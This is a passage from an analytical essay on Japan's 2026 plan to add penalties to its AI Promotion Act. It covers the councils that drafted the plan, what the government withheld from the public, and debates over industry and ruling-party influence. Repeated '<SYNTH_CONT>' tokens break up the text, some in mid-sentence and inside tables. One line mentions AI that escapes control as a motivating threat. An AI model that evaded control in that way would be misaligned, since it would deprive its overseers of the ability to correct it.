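The AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill on 27 November, according to a Jiji Press report in Tuoi Tre News, *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). The report's photograph shows Shiozaki at a meeting of "a working group" under the panel that day, so the seven members may be the ones who discussed the text. The government plans to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet.

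Providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures against cyberattacks, and AI operators would have to report serious incidents. The government could make recommendations, issue orders and punish businesses that disobeyed the orders. According to Jiji Press, the drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Kyodo, as relayed by the Chinese portal Sina, described the purpose more broadly as dealing with threats such as AI that behaves in unintended ways and escapes control.

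The size of the penalties is less certain. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), up to a year in prison for individuals, on-site inspections and the public naming of companies that do not comply. Jiji Press gives none of these details, and Faisal's article, written for a Pakistani technology site, does not link them to a government document. For comparison, a table the secretariat gave the working group lists maximum fines of 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million under the EU's rules, and $1 million under the US state laws.

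The proposal changed most between the draft and the outline:

| Subject | Draft (11 November) | Outline (18 November) | Bill, as Jiji Press reported it (27 November) | Similar request at the hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety duty | High-performance AI, specified risks | Same, with possible exemptions for specialised services | Advanced AI services must guard against cyberattacks | Anthropic Japan: rules only for the most advanced developers |
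| Reports | Information on risks | Reports of serious harm, and answers to government requests | Reports of serious incidents | Anthropic Japan; Google in part |
| Penalties | For disobeying an order | Also for failing to report; none for developing or using AI | For disobeying an order | None |
| Foreign services | Enforcement unsettled | Covered if used enough in Japan | OpenAI and Anthropic apparently in mind | SB Intuitions, Google |
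| Burden on companies | Not among the four elements | Protect trade secrets, avoid duplicate filings, align with foreign rules | No details | All three |
| AISI | Role under discussion | Larger role | No details | None |
| Performance threshold | Open | Open | No figure | None |

### Did the companies change the text?

The overlap is considerable, but much of it has other explanations. Members had already worried on 28 October about rules that foreign companies could ignore. Kishida had made alignment with international guidelines one of the four principles he gave the earlier study group in 2024. Companies also tend to ask for things they expect a government to accept, and may have talked to officials before the hearing. The timing shows only that what the companies told the group on 11 November cannot have produced the safety duty, the reports or the orders, because all three were already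 in the draft prepared for that meeting.

The companies are more likely to have influenced the passages on trade secrets and duplicate filings. 日本時事新聞 reports neither concern among the members' comments on 28 October, and neither was among the draft's four elements. SB Intuitions raised the first and Google the second, and both appeared in the outline a week later. Officials could still have added them unprompted, since both are ordinary safeguards in business regulation. A record of the discussion after the hearing could show whether a member took up the companies' arguments or the secretariat added the passages on its own.

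The companies did not get everything they wanted. The outline conflicts with Google's proposed limit on incident reports because it would also let the government collect information when serious harm is only threatened. Anthropic Japan, one of the companies the proposal would regulate, had supported risk reports every six months. The outline's five provisions do not include them, so the proposal is weaker in that respect than what the company had supported.

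### What the government withheld

The Cabinet Office's summary of the first meeting omits the speakers' names. It shows that one speaker suggested direct penalties and another warned against overreach, but not whether they were academics, lawyers or business members. The working group belongs to a council based on a cabinet order, yet it disclosed less than the communications ministry asked of informal panels in a 2005 note.

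The Cabinet Office also marked the papers from OpenAI Japan and Sakana AI "not public". Both companies may have had commercial or security reasons to ask for this. But OpenAI is one of the two companies Jiji Press thought the bill targeted, and nobody outside the process can compare what it asked for with what it got. The summary of the second meeting was still "in preparation" on 12 November, and the third meeting had no discussion to summarise.

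### The AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council

The council at which Kihara ordered the review has been more open. The Cabinet created it on 20 October, nine months after Takaichi cut the number of government bodies, to replace a 2023 council on digital reform. 日本時事新聞 reports that the council's rules require it to publish its minutes, although the chair can withhold parts. It met for thirty minutes on 22 October, and by 2 November the Digital Agency had published minutes with the remarks of nine outside experts, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI改革会議の初会合議事録、有識者9人の発言判明 AIエージェントの契約や自治体の費用負担* (2026).

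Kihara and Furukawa chair the council jointly. Eight ministers hold its thirteen ministerial posts, and its ten outside members include Shishido and Matsuo. It has a wider remit than the working group, covering regulation across the economy, digital infrastructure and the adoption of AI. 日本時事新聞 reported that the review of the AI Promotion Act was one of five topics proposed for the council's first meeting. Two bodies with different disclosure rules were therefore considering the same law.

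In November the council gained a panel of 12 experts on legal liability, also chaired by Shishido. The main problem, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026), is that current law does not make clear whether the user, the service provider or the developer is responsible for mistakes by an AI agent, which can carry out several tasks from one instruction. An agent might, for example, buy the wrong product or fail to cancel a hotel booking. Shiozaki, who also attends the working group, told the first meeting on 24 November that the rules should not leave "a vacuum of responsibility".

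The panel will also consider how much AI may do of the work reserved for licensed professionals. It planned to meet again on 3 December and settle its basic approach by the end of the year, according to 日本時事新聞, and its report could come as early as June 2027. Shishido's two roles could help keep the rules consistent, for instance on who counts as the provider of an AI service. They also give one professor a leading part in advising on AI companies' duties to both the state and their customers.

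## Do the councils build agreement, serve officials or serve industry?

Scholars and critics explain the shingikai in three ways. Some think organised groups use them to bargain until they reach a settlement they can all accept. Others think officials use them to pass off a ministry's own plan as independent advice. A third group thinks companies use them to shape the rules they will have to follow. The ruling LDP offers a rival account of AI policy, in which the party made its proposals first and the councils filled in the details.

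### Bargaining among organised groups

Frank Schwartz makes the best scholarly case that the councils build agreement. His *Advice and Consent* (1998) follows three decisions of the late 1980s: shortening the working week, creating a financial futures market and cutting the price of rice. Each set organised interests against each other, such as employers and unions over working hours, and the councils gave them a place to negotiate. In a review, Susan Pharr, a political scientist at Harvard, called the result "neopluralism, Japanese-style", meaning that many groups compete for influence but on unequal terms. According to the book's synopsis, small sets of narrowly focused interest groups still dominated policymaking. A council can therefore reach real agreement among its members at the expense of people outside it.

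If the AI councils worked to build agreement, they would seat the groups most likely to disagree, such as AI developers, workers, consumers, and the writers and artists whose work trains the models. Their actual members come from a narrower range of groups. The table counts members by their main job. It uses the Cabinet Office's lists for the AI Strategy Council, the AI Institutional Study Group and the AI Strategy Expert Panel, the names 日本時事新聞 gives for the legal review working group, and the communications ministry's list for a group revising the risk section of the AI Guidelines for Business.

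| Body | Academics | Companies and industry associations | Lawyers | Public or international bodies | Consumer or user groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Strategy Council | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| AI Institutional Study Group | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 14 |
| AI Strategy Expert Panel | 5 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| Legal review working group | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Business guidelines' risk group | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

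No trade union has a seat on any of the five. The study group had one member from an association of consumer advisers, but the government did not give the association a seat on the Expert Panel in 2025. It appointed all eight members of the AI Strategy Council to the panel, added five others from the study group, and gave the remaining three seats to executives of Sakana AI, the AI company ABEJA and the advertising group Hakuhodo DY.

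The communications ministry has appointed a wider range of members. An earlier, undated list of the 43 members of its Conference toward AI Network Society includes a housewives' federation, a telecom consumers' network and a group for older technology users, alongside Google, Microsoft, NEC and Fujitsu. By August 2026, only the older users' group among those three remained on the main conference, but the housewives' federation still sat on the conference's AI governance group, along with Google, Amazon Web Services, SoftBank and Rakuten. Including consumer and user groups did not produce stricter rules. The conference's guidelines were voluntary, like those of the other ministries, so membership alone is not a reliable guide to a council's policy.

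A separate panel under the Cabinet Office's Consumer Commission considers consumer questions about AI. On 29 October 2026, two law professors, Kyoko Ishida and Joji Shishido, who chairs the legal review working group, suggested to the panel that consumer centres and associations use AI to analyse complaints and alert the authorities (日本時事新聞, *消費者団体にもAIを 苦情の分析や当局への通報を提案 消費者委の専門調査会で法学者2人*, 2026). Shishido can pass concerns between the two bodies, but that is a poor substitute for direct negotiation between consumer groups and AI companies.

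The AI councils reached agreement. For example, nobody objected when the study group approved its report in February 2025. But the councils included so few likely opponents that their agreement is weak evidence of the kind of bargaining Schwartz described.

### Cover for officials

Japanese critics have long called the councils a *kakuremino*, a magic cloak that hides its wearer, because a ministry can use them to present its own plan as the advice of outsiders. *Making Policy with Bureaucrats and Experts* (Kim 2016) describes how officials can keep control even when they invite ordinary citizens to take part.

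Kim studied the unpopular pension reforms of the early 2000s, when the government put citizen representatives on its councils. Welfare officials set the goal, defined the agenda and steered discussion towards technical issues. The councils mostly adjusted the existing system and did not adequately address what the public urgently wanted. The citizen members lacked advocacy groups to support them. Public trust in pensions did not improve much, but the councils helped the government justify its reforms.

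Officials had similar advantages in AI policy. They were already refining a draft bill while the public commented on the study group's report. In 2026 they brought the legal review working group a proposal for penalties after one meeting. After the hearing with companies on 11 November, 日本時事新聞 reports, the members discussed five items:

- where to draw the line for high-performance AI;
- whether binding rules should cover providers or users, and which providers;
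- what duties to impose, what powers to give the government and what role to give AISI;
- what to add to existing laws and guidelines;
- any other points.

Members could argue about substance under the third item. But the list started from the secretariat's design, and a member who thought the whole approach was mistaken would have had to say so under "other points".

Kim's explanation fits the members of the legal review working group less well. Kim found a weakness in the citizen members of the pension councils, who faced specialists in a complicated field. The working group has no citizen members. It consists of specialists, including law professors and practising lawyers who can judge a draft bill as well as the officials can.

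Ishiba publicly ordered the bill and Takaichi publicly announced the review, so the government did not use the councils to hide its main decisions. The claim that officials control the councils is more convincing for the details of the rules, which the secretariat drafts and which get little public attention.

The risk section of the business guidelines covers more than twenty kinds of risk, from attacks that corrupt an AI's training data to people's over-reliance on AI, and companies can use it to check their own systems. The communications and economy ministries set up a nine-member group in August 2026 to revise it. The group's rules make openness the norm, but the ministries withheld the secretariat's explanatory papers for all three meetings between August and October, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026). The minutes record that members held a discussion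 but leave out what they said. A progress report to the communications ministry's AI governance group on 30 October was also for members only.

The group's rules allow exceptions, for instance when a paper could harm someone's interests or the chair thinks secrecy is necessary. The ministries may also have worried that companies would treat an unfinished list as official. But they gave no reason on the page where the minutes appear. 日本時事新聞 argued that they should give one and publish at least an outline of the new categories, since the revised guidelines are not due until late March 2027. Without the papers or the members' remarks, outsiders cannot tell whether an expert or an official proposed a given risk on the list.

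### How much public comment can change

Public consultation should let people without a council seat influence the text. In June 2026 the government asked for comments on its draft second AI Basic Plan. The Japan Association of New Economy (JANE), a business association, sent 25 comments and began by complaining that it had less than a week to respond. It asked for about a month, and said it had made the same complaint about the guidelines under Article 13 of the AI Promotion Act. JANE accepted that the consultation was voluntary, but thought the plan's influence was too wide for such a short deadline. The Cabinet Office (2026) dated the final plan 14 July, three weeks after JANE sent its comments, which left enough time to correct wording but little time to rethink policy.

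A longer consultation might not have achieved more. Four weeks of comments on the study group's report led to no changes that the secretariat considered substantive.

Something similar happened at a statutory council, the Council for Cultural Affairs, which advises on cultural policy. Its 2024 paper on AI and copyright drew a very large public response. Writers and artists had a stake in whether companies could train AI on their work, but the paper explained how existing law applies to AI and could not change that law. CSIS's *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation* lists guidance on existing law, including copyright, among the approaches the government pursued that year.

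The dispute continued after the paper. Two years later, the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) said that copyright holders' concerns were "rising further". It urged the Cabinet Office to use the AI Promotion Act to question services that often produce infringing material. The council's legal status and the size of the response made the objections highly visible, but neither obliged the government to act on them.

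### Industry's influence

Suspicion of regulatory capture begins with the number of seats companies hold. They have seven of the sixteen on the Expert Panel, just under the half that the 1999 plan on councils allows any one side, and six of the nine in the risk group. However, companies' interests differ. An insurer such as Tokio Marine, which has an employee in the risk group, may want to know a lot about an AI system's dangers before relying on it, while a company that sells AI may prefer to disclose less.

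Sakana AI presents a clearer conflict of interest. Ren Ito, its co-founder and chief operating officer, sits on the Expert Panel. The working group under that panel heard from Sakana AI in November, and the company's paper remains secret. The panel may therefore have to judge a proposal on which Ito's company has given undisclosed advice. Ito does not belong to the working group, and a company can legitimately give evidence and have an executive on an advisory body. The government could still reduce the conflict by publishing the paper or asking Ito to sit out the panel's discussion of the proposal.

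Public spending creates another conflict of interest, because some members of the Expert Panel work for businesses that could benefit from spending they recommend. The panel, which advises on the Basic Plan, includes AI developers and the head of Sakura Internet, a data-centre company. The government promises more investment in the plan, and the economy ministry's GENIAC programme has helped developers of AI models obtain computing power since February 2024. The official list gives only members' names and positions. It would be more useful if it also disclosed subsidies, government contracts and large shareholdings.

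All seven company members come from Japanese firms, which suggests a subtler kind of capture, in which domestic companies favor rules that burden their foreign competitors. The penalties proposed in 2026 appear to be aimed mainly at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Japanese firms might well welcome such a law. But any rule based on capability would apply first to the leading American developers, whoever sat on the panel. Anthropic Japan also supported binding rules for the most advanced developers, which is hard to explain if the proposal was meant only to hurt foreign competitors.

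JANE's comments are a better test of industry's influence because the association wrote them months before the government proposed penalties. It wanted self-regulation under guidelines to remain the basis of AI policy. It also asked the government to consult industry widely during the review of the Act and not to make companies reveal trade secrets. Officials had therefore heard the concern about trade secrets long before SB Intuitions raised it at the hearing. The working group heard from companies and protected trade secrets, but it still proposed penalties. This suggests that companies had more influence over how burdensome the rules were than over whether to regulate.

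There is a reasonable defence of giving companies so many seats when a council writes voluntary rules. Companies know how their systems work and where they fail, and a guideline they consider unworkable will protect nobody. They are also more likely to follow a guideline they helped to write.

JANE itself cast doubt on the last step, arguing that companies have no incentive to comply with soft law unless doing so reduces their liability when something goes wrong. If so, a company may agree to a guideline and still ignore it. The defence also weakens once the government moves to hard law, since companies must obey an order whether or not they consent. Officials would still need companies' technical knowledge, but they can get that from a hearing.

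### The ruling party's account

The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) has published AI white papers since 2023 and claims much of the credit for Japan's AI policy. Its *AI White Paper 2024* said that the previous year's recommendations "have largely been realized or are being implemented". By May 2026 the LDP was describing the proposals of three white papers as "reliably translated into real policy". Its examples include the creation of the AI Strategy Council, the business guidelines and the AI Promotion Act.

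The LDP says that a bill drafted by members of its working group became the foundation of the Act, but the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *2025 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2025) traces the Act to the study group's interim report. The timing favours the party's account. As Ichikawa notes, the party was already considering legislation, based on trends in Europe and the United States, months before the study group first met. But the Act left out the compulsory reporting that the party had wanted. The LDP therefore has a stronger claim to have put a law on the agenda than to have decided what it said.

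The party's influence is easier to see in 2026. In May it asked the Cabinet Office to consider penalties for "bad-faith operators" that ignored requests under Article 16 of the Act. Takaichi announced the review two months later, and the working group's outline cited refusals of such requests as a reason for new powers. The draft Basic Plan also shared some of the party's language. Passages JANE quoted in June call for an open "AI sovereignty" and "responsible agile governance", both prominent ideas in the white paper.

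The two processes shared people. An annex to the white paper lists the seven members of the party subcommittee's working group. Three of them, the law professor Naoto Ikegai and the lawyers Atsushi Okada and Keiji Tonomura, also sit on the government's seven-member legal review working group. When the government asked that group how to revise the Act, these three had already advised a party body that wanted penalties considered. They may have disagreed with the party, and Japan may have few experts in AI law to choose from. Still, the overlap weakens the group's support for penalties as independent confirmation of the party's view.

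Officials and council members could also have influenced the party, so an idea that appears first in the white paper may have started with one of them. Another annex lists 26 sessions that the party held between October 2025 and April 2026. Cabinet Office officials spoke at five of them, twice about drafts of the first Basic Plan. Matsuo, the Expert Panel's chair, spoke at a session on national AI strategy.

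Companies also had access to the party. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke in October 2025, and Sakana AI's Ito and speakers from Google, NTT and Palantir also took part. The party heard from a copyright association and from groups worried about AI imitations of performers' voices, but the list of speakers includes no consumer association or trade union, interests that were also missing from the Expert Panel.
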